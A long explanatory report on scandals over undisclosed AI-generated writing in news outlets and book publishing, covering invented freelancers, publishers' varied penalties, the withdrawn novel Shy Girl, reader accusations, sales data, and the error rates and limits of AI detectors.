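In May 2025 Wired published a story by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who may not exist, and took it down soon afterwards when Blanchard made an unusual request about payment. In August Jacob Furedi, editor of Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch from Blanchard and alerted Press Gazette, whose reporters could not trace most of the people in Blanchard's published work. Business Insider, SFGate and other titles removed their articles only after this investigation. Wired later called its story an AI fabrication and said it had published it without the usual fact-check or a senior editor's reading.

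Business Insider first removed two essays by Blanchard. The Daily Beast then reported that the site had deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 other bylines, and by September Press Gazette put the total at 38. According to the Washington Post, editor's notes replaced the author pages of 19 people. Editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told staff in a memo that the additional essays had raised doubts about the authors' "identity or veracity". The total therefore counts essays that Business Insider no longer trusted, and some may have been written by humans using false names.

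Readers often learn little from such removals. Several publications took down articles by another freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, in late 2025, after Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local, a Toronto magazine, found that people quoted in them denied speaking to her. The Guardian attributed its removal to "editorial standards reasons", and Outrider and Dwell posted similar notices. The Mississippi Free Press used much the same wording for its deleted column, though its editor explained the affair elsewhere. Only the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland told its readers plainly that the quotations were probably fabricated. Readers who returned to the other articles' pages could not learn which parts were false or that anyone suspected AI.

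Editors' suspicion, however, has spilled over onto writers who have done nothing wrong. After the invoice affair, Edwards pulled three more columns that showed similar signs, and called it unfortunate to have to treat new writers with such suspicion. The Grind, a small Toronto magazine, delayed an issue in June 2025 after its editors suspected seven commissioned articles. It now vets new writers more closely and uses AI detectors. The added suspicion falls partly on honest newcomers, because they have no record that an editor can check.

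### Crikey's ban on AI

Crikey is an Australian news website whose guidelines prohibit the use of AI. In March 2026 it ran an article about ethical influence by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it and that Crikey should have said so. The case involved no invented people or quotations.

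The next day Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, announced that the contributor had confirmed using AI "in some aspects of its production". Tarnawsky described using ChatGPT to proofread the piece, check that it made sense, and suggest alternative subheadings and, in some cases, better phrasing. Crikey removed the article and three earlier ones in the series. Black conceded that Crikey had never sent Tarnawsky its guidelines.

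Several other publications faced similar admissions in 2026, and their responses varied widely:

| Publication | What the writer had used AI for | What the publisher did |
|---|---|---|
| Crikey | Proofreading, subheadings, some phrasing | Removed four articles |
| The Saturday Paper (also Tarnawsky) | Research, and as a thesaurus | Kept the article and added a note |
| Sydney Morning Herald | Drafting from the writer's own research | Removed the article and reported on the affair |
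| Financial Times | Condensing a longer draft | Kept the article and added a note |
| Wall Street Journal | "Everything", though not "the whole thing" | Kept the article and defended it |

The Wall Street Journal ran a piece by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller that the AI detector Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller compared using AI to using a calculator. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, told critics that what mattered was whether the argument was the author's own. Pangram rated a Financial Times piece by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann as 79% AI.

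The penalty therefore depended far more on each publisher's rules than on how much of the text was AI-generated. Crikey removed four articles over what the writer called editing help, while the Wall Street Journal stood by an article that a detector classified as entirely AI-generated. A total ban is easy to state and spares editors from arguing over how much AI text is acceptable, but it treats a contributor who asked for a better subheading the same as one who generated the whole column. That gives contributors little reason to be candid. Tarnawsky's answer is the main evidence of the breach at Crikey, and a denial might have kept the articles online.

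Crikey's readers did not get enough information to judge between Walsh's claim that AI wrote much of the article and Tarnawsky's claim that AI mostly checked it. "Better phrasings" could mean three sentences or thirty. Marked-up drafts or the chatbot conversation could have settled the matter, but neither seems to have become public, and removing the articles made it harder for readers to examine the prose. The Financial Times did better by leaving the text in place and explaining in a note at the top what AI had been used for and which rule this broke.

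The Sydney Morning Herald deleted an article by Cath Ellis, a professor who studies academic integrity and AI, but gave readers still more evidence about how it was written. The Herald listed signs of AI writing, including groups of three and short sentences of the form "It is not this. It is that." It also printed Ellis's defence that the article was written "with" AI, not "by" it. The university added that Ellis had given Microsoft's Copilot 40,000 words of original material, so readers had evidence for either side.

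### Jobs, traffic and revenue

None of these publishers seems to have released figures for cancelled subscriptions, and no survey compared readers' trust in any of them before and after it was caught. The recorded consequences are layoffs, a sale and a loss of search traffic, most of which have other possible causes.

The CNET case has the longest record. In early March 2023, about five weeks after the audit, CNET laid off roughly 10% of its staff, according to *CNET Lays Off Staff After AI-Generated Articles Cause Errors and Plagiarism Scandal* (2023), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, and its title doesn't establish that the scandal caused the layoffs. Guglielmo moved from editor-in-chief to another post around the same time. Red Ventures, which had bought CNET for $500 million in 2020, sold it to the publisher Ziff Davis for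 about $100 million in August 2024, according to TheWrap's *Ziff Davis to Buy CNET for $100 Million*.

Techdirt's *Dogged By ‘AI’ ClickBait Scandals, CNET (Once Valued At $1.8 Billion) Sold* (2024) links the low price to the scandal in its headline. That argument is weak because CNET had lost more than 70% of its value before it published any of the AI explainers. CBS had bought the site for $1.8 billion in 2008, according to the New York Times report quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2024). Axios' *Red Ventures sells CNET to Ziff Davis* (2024) lists a slower advertising market, plunging traffic, rising interest rates and a sales structure that did not suit the owner. It also lists damage to the brand's reputation but does not estimate how much that contributed.

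Falling traffic could reflect lost trust, but it could equally mean that Google was sending CNET fewer visitors. The AI stories made up about 1% of what CNET published in those months, so a large drop caused by lost trust would mean that readers had turned away from human-written articles as well. CNET still had 38 million visitors in June 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a mass boycott.

In January 2024 Arena Group missed a payment for the right to publish Sports Illustrated, lost the licence and announced mass layoffs. Arena's finances are a much more likely cause than the scandal over its shopping reviews. A few reviews could not have caused a debt of that kind, although the scandal is unlikely to have helped Arena with advertisers.

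Brown Brothers Media suffered the clearest loss, which came through Google. In 2025 the company had boasted of 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot check. A.V. Club's *Read This* (2026) reports that this was more than NPR's and nearly as many as the Washington Post's. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, where its articles often filled the top of the "For You" page in Google News. When Futurism first contacted Google, it got a generic comment and saw no lasting action.

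That changed after the investigation appeared on 17 September. Within about two weeks, the sites had disappeared from Google News and searches for their exact names no longer led to them, according to Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026). By 30 September, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Unlike at CNET, these events happened close together and have no obvious alternative cause.

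But the sequence is weak evidence about readers' trust. Many had reached Space Daily or VegOut by tapping a headline that Google showed them, not by seeking out the sites. They lost the chance to visit before most could have heard of the investigation, so nobody can know whether they would have stayed away by choice.

Clickout Media, a British company, bought gaming sites such as The Escapist, dismissed human staff and brought in AI writers with fake portraits and biographies. Google dropped some of its sites from search results after Press Gazette reported on them in March 2026. Google then dropped the report too, because of a bogus copyright complaint, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*. Exposure can quickly cut off the search traffic a publisher depends on, but the report itself can also become harder for the public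 to find.

Individual writers have faced more visible consequences than most publishers. Besides the case of King Features and Buscaglia, the New York Times parted with the freelancer whose book review had borrowed from The Guardian, and the technology site Ars Technica fired a reporter whose story contained quotations made up by AI. Both publications told readers why. These dismissals show how seriously editors took the offence, but not whether readers thought better or worse of the publications as a result.

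### AI, false facts or invented people

Most of these scandals combine AI with something that people would condemn anyway, such as a fake expert or a made-up quotation. The Sports Illustrated case partly separates the two, because Arena denied the use of AI but admitted the false names. The denial did little to calm the reaction. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the magazine's union said that staff were horrified and demanded a commitment to basic journalistic standards, which in its view ruled out both computer-written stories and fake people. Even if Arena's account is true, readers relied on the outdoor experience of a reviewer who had none, which is a serious deception in a product review, whoever wrote it.

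In their apologies, publishers also treated false identities and errors as the offence, rather than the use of AI itself. Brown Brothers said that inventing contributors was wrong but continued to draft articles with AI. CNET corrected its errors and said it would restart the tool once it had confidence in it. Business Insider's memo was about identity and truthfulness. Publishers have an interest in this view because it leaves them free to keep using AI.

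The opinion articles of 2026, by contrast, had real authors and no known factual errors, but some people were still angry. Michael Socolow, a journalism professor, called Hausmann's article "AI slop" and said it would make it harder to encourage students to write with style. Druckenmiller's use of AI drew a backlash on social media even before the author confirmed it. So AI use alone was enough to anger some critics. They include several academics who teach writing or study AI, and they may care about it more than the average subscriber does.

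These critics object to different things. Walsh criticised Crikey because nobody had declared the AI, a problem that a line under the headline could have fixed. A label would not resolve Hune-Brown's objection. He thought that Goldiee's Guardian essay about music was a good piece that people could enjoy, but said it had "no value to me if it's not created by a person".

Anger at AI is also hard to separate from anger at errors. CNET had to correct more than half of its AI stories, and the audit of American newspapers found false claims far more often in articles labelled as AI than in those labelled as human. A reader who dislikes finding AI in the news may object to the use of AI itself, or may expect the article to be wrong.

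## Shy Girl: a novel withdrawn after readers suspected AI

Readers expect novelists to make things up, so fiction avoids one complication of the newspaper cases. Readers suspected AI from the prose of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by the American writer Mia Ballard, which had no fake experts or false quotations to alert them. Its publisher, Hachette, withdrew the novel in March 2026. It seems to be the first commercial novel a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use, according to a New York Times report quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

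Ballard self-published the book in February 2025. Its heroine is a lonely young woman who agrees to live as a rich man's pet so that he will pay off her debts. The novel became a minor hit on TikTok, and by June Hachette's British arm had bought it from Ballard without going through an agent. The British edition came out in November and sold 1,800 print copies. Orbit, one of Hachette's American imprints, planned a US edition for spring 2026.

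### Who noticed, and when

The best-known accusation came from a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* dates the post to mid-2025, but Landymore's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* and Cavender's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use* both date it to January 2026. January is better supported, and it fits the timing of a YouTube video that followed. On 19 January, a reviewer called frankie's shelf posted "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop", which runs for two hours and forty minutes and had more than a million views before any newspaper covered the story.

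The accusations began before the January post. When the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy looked into the book in February 2026, he received a link to a Reddit thread that was already a year old. McIlroy (2026), in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, dates the first accusations to five or six months before Hachette's American announcement of 30 July 2025. Some readers were therefore suspicious at about the time the book first appeared, nearly a year before many others heard of the accusations.

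Most readers gave no sign of suspecting AI. The book averaged about 3.5 out of 5 stars from some 4,900 ratings on the review site Goodreads, although at least one reviewer gave it one star and complained of AI. Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside* mentions an earlier dispute over the cover art, which may have made some people more inclined to think badly of Ballard.

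People in publishing did no better than the amateurs. The Publishers Weekly review opened by calling the novel "lackluster" and short of new ideas, which criticized its quality rather than questioning its authorship. McIlroy compared the self-published and British editions and found that Hachette's editors had corrected the text and added a section. They had gone through it line by line, apparently without suspecting AI.

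### Hachette's decision

Hachette received a warning about two months before it acted. *The Cancelled AI Horror Book from Hachette from Becky's Perspective and Experience* (Becky, 2026) is by a horror reviewer who was reading the novel for the trade magazine Booklist when colleagues mentioned the allegations. Becky was unwilling to risk the magazine's reputation unless the publisher stood behind the book, and wrote to Hachette's library marketing team in January. Hachette did not answer, even after a reminder in early February.

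McIlroy heard about the book in early February from an employee of Pangram, the AI-detection company, which stands to gain from such stories. McIlroy obtained the British edition and sent it to Pangram, which classified 78.4% of it as AI-generated. Two other detectors supported that result. McIlroy took the findings to the New York Times, whose reporter worked on them for about five weeks.

Hachette decided to drop the novel a day after the Times presented its evidence, according to The Washington Times (2026). The publisher described a "lengthy investigation in recent weeks". *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports its statement that Orbit had made the decision before the article appeared. These accounts are compatible, since a publisher may investigate a book for weeks and decide only after a newspaper contacts it. But if the investigation lasted as long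 as Hachette says, the British edition stayed on sale during it.

Hachette said it requires original work and expects authors to say whether they used AI. It did not say publicly how much of the novel it believed to be AI-generated. Wall suggests that copyright may have been a large part of its reasoning, because American law protects only work with a human author. On that view, Hachette could have dropped the book because it had doubts, without concluding that Ballard had lied.

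### Ballard's account

Ballard denies using AI. In a comment under the YouTube video, reproduced in The Daily Dot's *The book is dead*, she wrote that she could not afford a professional editor and had accepted help from a member of her writing group, who changed a lot of the wording and encouraged her to be more poetic. She wrote that she realised only later that this person might have run parts of the book through an AI tool. She had faced no such accusations over her first book, *Sugar*, which someone else had edited. She also admitted that she should have reread the text carefully before publishing it.

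Ballard later gave the Times a similar account and said she could not go into detail because she was pursuing legal action. Reports differ on whether the editor was a friend, an acquaintance or someone she hired. Many Reddit users doubted the story because she has not named the editor publicly and because they thought an author would have rejected such extensive changes. Her comment partly answers them, since she says she knew the wording had changed and went along with it.

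The detector's score of 78% does not show whether the novel began as Ballard's draft or as a prompt. If the score is roughly right, though, the AI did far more than tidy a few sentences. Ballard also wrote that the traditionally published edition had none of the editing and formatting faults in the video. That may be true, but McIlroy tested the Hachette edition, so whatever Pangram detected was still there after the publisher's copy-editing.

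Nobody has proved that *Shy Girl* contains AI text. If it does, nobody outside the affair knows how much, who put it there or whether Ballard knew. The draft she gave her editor could resolve most of these questions, but it does not seem to be public. McIlroy, who commissioned the test, regards detector scores as guidance, not proof of guilt.

The withdrawal also meant that no one could see how readers would have responded. McIlroy thought Hachette could have published the novel with a clear notice and let people judge, which would at least have produced some sales figures. McIlroy expects authors to conclude that they could lose a contract by admitting to even one AI-written sentence.

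The clearest account of lost trust comes from Becky, who no longer knew whether to trust Run for It, the Orbit horror line that was to publish the novel. Becky felt inclined to refuse every book the line sent, but recognised that this would punish authors who had done nothing wrong. Distrust had spread from one novel to the line's other books, and Hachette's silence caused this at least as much as the AI did.

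### The clues in the prose

The case against *Shy Girl* rested largely on stylistic habits. The clues below come from Wall, The Daily Dot and The Post's *‘Shy Girl’ controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026), except the last, which Becky discusses.

| Clue | Why it is weak evidence alone |
|---|---|
| Groups of three, even for the position of a door latch | Models learned this habit from human writers, who have always used it |
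| An adjective before almost every noun, and frequent similes | Many inexperienced writers overwrite, and Ballard is also a poet |
| The word "sharp" 186 times | Writers have pet words, and the count comes with no figure for similar novels |
| Em dashes | Novelists used them long before chatbots existed |
| Frequent mentions of scents | Ballard has said that what it feels like to live in a body interests her more than plot |
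| Baffling formatting | Ballard had no professional formatter and a broken laptop |
| Dull or shallow writing | Most human books are no better than fine |

A stylistic habit is evidence of AI writing only to the extent that it is more common in AI novels than in human novels of the same kind. Readers rarely know either rate, but suppose that 60% of AI-written horror novels and 30% of human ones overuse adjectives. Finding that habit in a book would then double the odds that AI wrote it. A reader who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to about 18%, which is too low to justify an accusation.

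Several clues are stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as their number suggests. Adjectives, similes and groups of three may all come from the same effort to sound poetic, so counting them separately overstates the case for AI. The experienced freelancers who reliably spotted AI articles used similar clues, but they were reading short nonfiction, where ornate prose stands out more than in a horror novel.

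Close readers can also disagree about the same passages. In *Dog Eat Dog*, the essayist chandlerks admires the YouTube video's attention to language but disputes some of its observations. Becky had another reason to be cautious, as she had learned to be wary of anonymous accusations against women of colour.

### "AI-generated" as an insult

Some readers blame AI for bad writing that cannot have come from it. In Dibia's collection of Amazon reviews, one reviewer complained in 2024 that most of a 2018 book was "AI generated". Another wrote that a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT, which did not exist until late 2022.

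Dibia used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 863 critical reviews of bestsellers in eight categories, and the model classified 38 of them (4.4%) as alleging AI authorship. The rate was much higher for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but that figure comes from 13 accusations against only three books.

Dibia distinguishes ambient from corroborated suspicion. Ambient suspicion usually comes from a single reviewer, who uses "AI-generated" as a general insult for writing they find formulaic. Suspicion is corroborated when several reviewers of the same book make the accusation and cite concrete evidence. For example, a buyer of a colouring book noticed that a little figure on a tree stump had leaves growing out of its head. Eight of the 78 books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers of four of these had concrete evidence.

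Most accusers had less to go on. Dibia classified 36 of the accusations by the main reason given:

| Main reason | Accusations |
|---|---|
| Prose style | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as faulty images | 4 |
| An author who could not be traced | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

Only the nine accusations about visible output, untraceable authors or factual errors rest mainly on something another person could check without judging the prose. Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amazon reviewers can read earlier reviews and repeat their accusations.

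The subject of a book also affects whether readers blame AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books in the three AI categories also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% of those for gardening, history and self-help books. Readers of books about AI may think of this explanation more readily, or more of those books may really be AI-written. Dibia could not tell which, because the study did not measure whether people or AI wrote the books.

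A book can keep a good star rating even when reviewers openly suspect that AI wrote it. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide, averaged 4.1 stars and had 4,603 reviews. Dibia collected 18 of its critical reviews, mostly those that Amazon ranked as most helpful, and nine of them alleged AI authorship. The average doesn't show why people gave their ratings, and a few critics barely affect it. Even if all nine gave one star, deleting their reviews would raise the average by less than a hundredth of a star. Shoppers would have to open the reviews to learn of the suspicion. Most buyers of a book with that title may also not have minded AI authorship.

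Books that drew accusations of AI use did not have worse sales ranks either. Their median rank in their categories was 5.5, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Dibia took every book from a bestseller list, so any book that suspicion had kept off the list would be missing.

The study has serious limits. Dibia, its only author, was also the only person who checked the model's scores, and did so on 50 reviews. Two of the 38 supposed accusations did not allege AI authorship. The numbers in each category are so small that a reasonable change of method could change the results. For instance, leaving out books published before 2023 raises the rate for computer security and programming books from 3.3% to 7.2%, although both figures are based on the same seven reviews. None of the eight categories was fiction, so the rates may not apply to novels like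 *Shy Girl*.

### How undisclosed AI novels sell

Sales records cover all buyers, not just those who write reviews. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 novels through Pangram and matched the results to daily Amazon sales. The novels, nearly all self-published, came out between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers excluded titles with almost no sales, then sampled at random within each genre. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated content to it but, as Dibia notes, did not show this information to shoppers.

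The researchers classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its passages. They then compared sales from any pre-orders and the first 90 days after release:

| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

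By these figures, the average book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as the average book with none. Buyers saw no disclosure, so this gap is not a disclosure penalty. The books with AI text may have been worse, or their authors may have had fewer followers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel in which books whose previews looked AI-written also earned lower ratings, which is consistent with a difference in quality. Suspicion of AI may also have put off some buyers.

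Low sales per book can still be profitable when each book costs almost nothing to write. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 of each. A few AI books sell far better. The most successful book with substantial AI text in the sample earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year. *Shy Girl*, which Pangram's score would also place in the substantial-AI group, sold 1,800 print copies in Britain, though that figure excludes its self-published sales. Books with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

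AI books may reduce human authors' income even if no reader feels deceived. Among books with no AI text, those released in 2025 earned less early revenue per book than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genre groups. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI had spread latest and least, and early revenue per book rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with AI books crowding out human ones, but genres differ in many other ways, and the researchers do not claim to have shown the cause.

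The sales show that undisclosed AI text did not stop large numbers of people from buying a novel, but not whether those people noticed it. Readers pay after seeing little more than a short preview, so someone who recognises AI prose in the third chapter already counts as a sale. Other readers may have guessed and not cared. The sales figures also do not separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where trying an unknown author costs nothing extra.

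A better test would be whether readers come back for an author's next book. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that prolific AI pen names might build a loyal following, but they have no data on this or on how many buyers would not have bought the books if Amazon had labelled them.

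## Writers who deny using AI

Like Mia Ballard, at least one other writer lost a deal in 2026 while denying any use of AI. In the autumn, similar disputes broke out over a newspaper essay by Jonathan Alpert and novels by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens and Thélyson Orélien. All three deny the accusations, and nobody has proved them. The evidence ranges from a detector's score to traces in the writer's files.

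### Jonathan Alpert's essay

On 25 November 2026 the New York Times published an opinion essay by Alpert, a psychotherapist, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers soon posted screenshots from the detector Pangram, which classified more than 70% of the text as AI-generated. Harrison Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* and then tested other articles by Alpert. Several from 2026 scored above 90%, and a handful scored 100%. Articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 essay in the same newspaper, were classified as entirely human.

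Alpert told Harrison Dupré that he had not used AI for any of these articles, that the Times essay had gone through several rounds of revision with its editors, and that some of the criticism was probably political. When Harrison Dupré asked whether AI had generated or edited any of the published text, Alpert answered, "I wrote the article myself," and added that he occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. Since May the Times has forbidden contributors to use generative AI even to "clean up" or "rephrase" their writing. Some grammar tools now run on language models, so a writer who accepts their suggestions could break that rule without realising it. The Times did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment.

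The older articles are the most useful evidence here because they count against the simplest innocent explanation, that Alpert has always written in a way that Pangram mistakes for AI. Alpert says his style has changed a lot since then and that many editors have shaped it. That is possible, but Pangram would have to mistake the new style for AI in articles for several publications with different editors. The run of high scores makes a one-off error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote the articles or only rephrased Alpert's drafts.

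### How a detector reaches its score

Pangram is itself a language model. Developers train such detectors on texts of known origin to recognize patterns of wording that are more common in AI text than in human text. An AI detector cannot point to an original source, as a plagiarism checker can. According to Russell and colleagues, Pangram gives each segment of a text a score, which is the probability that AI generated it. GPTZero estimates how likely a document is to be human-written, AI-written or mixed, and picks the most likely category.

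The percentage in screenshots like those of Alpert's essay is the share of the text that Pangram classifies as AI-generated. If Pangram classifies seven of an essay's ten equal segments as AI-generated, the result is 70%. That does not mean there is a 70% chance that the writer used AI, or that AI did 70% of the work. A writer who spent a month on research and then had a chatbot rewrite every paragraph could score 100%.

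### Error rates in independent tests

The leading detectors rarely flag text written without AI. In the audit of American newspapers, Pangram's false-alarm rate was about 0.1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran both detectors on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. With a sample of that size, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%. These tests also used mostly short nonfiction in English, so they provide little evidence about novels or writing in French.

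AI-edited text is much harder to classify. Karr and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworked older abstracts and 80% of the reworked recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers describe the model's changes as light editing of a kind that many guidelines allow. But rewriting a whole abstract is more than light editing, so the results do not show that an ordinary spelling checker would set off a detector.

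The study by Karr and colleagues shows that a high score is a poor guide to how much AI a writer used. Even with a stricter cut-off, which flagged a text only if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1, Pangram flagged about 80% of the reworked recent abstracts. AI use was much harder to detect when it was deliberately hidden than when AI had only polished a draft. After the team ran the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, both detectors missed at least 96% of them.

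Non-native writers have particular reason to worry about false accusations, because earlier research found that detectors wrongly flagged them more often. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found no sign of this in GPTZero when they examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was available, and it made no more false alarms for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But the researchers counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero gave it that label with high confidence. A publisher that also accuses writers whose work is labelled "mixed" can't assume the same low error rate.

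### How many flagged writers are innocent

Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations if most writers are honest. Suppose that publishers receive 10,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 500, and use a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It will flag 475 AI manuscripts and 95 human ones, so 95 of the 570 flagged writers, or one in six, are innocent. In general,

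innocent share = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

where p is the proportion of manuscripts that AI wrote, c the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f the proportion of human manuscripts that it wrongly flags.

The answer depends heavily on which published error rates are used. The second and third rows below use the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the newspaper audit and catch rates from Karr and colleagues. Pangram caught 97.3% of the recent abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, and 3.4% of all the AI versions of recent abstracts after they were humanized.

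| Detector and text | AI manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Innocent among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 475 | 95 | 1 in 6 |
| Pangram, AI text left as it is | 487 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 50 |
| Pangram, all AI text humanized | 17 | 9 or 10 | More than 1 in 3 |

The second row is reassuring, but its false-alarm rate was measured on newspaper opinion pieces. If the rate for novels were 1%, about one in six flagged writers would again be innocent.

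AI-polished manuscripts could account for far more flags than outright detector errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,500 human authors wrote their own books and then had AI improve the prose, as in the experiment on abstracts. Pangram would flag roughly 640 to 800 of these books, which is more than the total number of fully AI-written manuscripts. Whether these authors did anything wrong depends on what the publisher allows, which a detector can't determine.

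The calculation also assumes that someone tests every manuscript and knows nothing else about the writers. A writer with several flagged articles, like Alpert, is more likely to have used AI than a typical flagged writer. But anyone can now run any published article through a detector, and people have little reason to post a "human" result. The accusations that spread online will therefore include a disproportionate number of the detector's mistakes.

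### Wild Horse Country

The sale of O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, fell through in November 2026 because of a single AI detector result. A British publisher told the author's agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, that the detector Pangram had found signs of AI generation. O'Keefe wrote to colleagues the same day that she could no longer represent O'Connor Mertens and would cancel every deal already agreed. The journalist Jeff Sneider published the letter in a newsletter, and Kathleen Schmidt reposted it on Substack. The deals reportedly included a two-book agreement with the German publisher Ullstein, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item on a site that sells AI writing software.

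O'Keefe had taken more care than most of the editors in the newspaper cases. She had asked O'Connor Mertens about AI before signing her, and the agency's contract forbids using it for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had run portions of the novel through two other detectors, Grammarly's and Winston, and both classified them as human-written. O'Connor Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans.

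O'Connor Mertens admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but denies using a language model for her prose. She says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the book, and she is taking legal advice, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

In the letter, O'Keefe wrote that Pangram's results "contradict that narrative". That is too strong, because a detector's result can make a denial less likely to be true but can't contradict it the way a chatbot log could. The letter also omits the score. But the two earlier passes don't clear O'Connor Mertens, because O'Keefe had tested only portions of the book and detectors often disagree about edited text. For example, GPTZero passed many of the reworked abstracts that Pangram flagged.

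O'Keefe wrote of a "significant question-mark" and said she was acting "out of an abundance of caution". An agent sells books partly by vouching that they are what they appear to be, and after Pangram's result she could no longer do that. Her caution protected the agency and the publishers, but if Pangram was wrong, nearly all the harm fell on O'Connor Mertens.

### Thélyson Orélien's novel

Quebec writer Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") became the autumn's main French-language literary controversy. The accusations of AI use at first relied on a detector. In October the novel fell out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). Orélien admitted to plagiarism but denied using AI.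 He had been gathering evidence that he wrote the book without it, but his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, confirmed that he had given up.

On 21 October Boréal announced that AI had played a part in writing the novel, although Orélien had assured it several times that he never used AI for it. The publisher ended its relationship with him and said it would not reprint the novel or publish other books by him, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). It did not say it would recall copies already in shops.

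The new evidence was traces of AI that Boréal had found in the metadata of working documents, a form of provenance data, according to Legouge's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* (2026). These traces are stronger evidence than a detector score because they don't depend on style. But they don't show what the AI tool did, and Boréal admitted that it could not establish this and that there might never be a definitive answer (Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026)). Orélien still disputed the accusations after Boréal cut ties with him, according to ntv's *Verlag trennt sich von Autor Thélyson Orélien* (2026).

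The German publisher Rowohlt took longer to decide. It announced on 13 November that it would not publish the translation it had planned for spring 2027 (Knipphals, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, 2026). Its stated reason was that undisclosed AI use undermines authorship (Entangled Text, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel*, 2026). Knipphals's headline calls the book "AI-written", which is a stronger claim than Boréal's finding.

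Sales had begun to slow before Boréal's announcement. The slowdown could reflect distrust of AI, but also the plagiarism, the lost chance of a prize or the usual decline after a book's first weeks.

### What writers can offer as proof

No record can prove that a writer never opened a chatbot. Writers can at most show that they did a lot of work themselves, which may not answer the accusation. A notebook of characters and plots, like O'Connor Mertens's, is good evidence that the ideas are the author's own, but it doesn't show who wrote the sentences, which are what a detector measures.

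Drafts are better evidence because they show the sentences changing. But a model can also produce a series of drafts, or an author may use one only for the last revision. Running the detector on each draft would help. If Pangram passed the first seven drafts of *Wild Horse Country* and flagged the eighth, O'Connor Mertens could look for what changed between them, perhaps a setting in her grammar software. If it flagged the first draft, late polishing could not explain the result. O'Keefe does not mention such a test in the letter.

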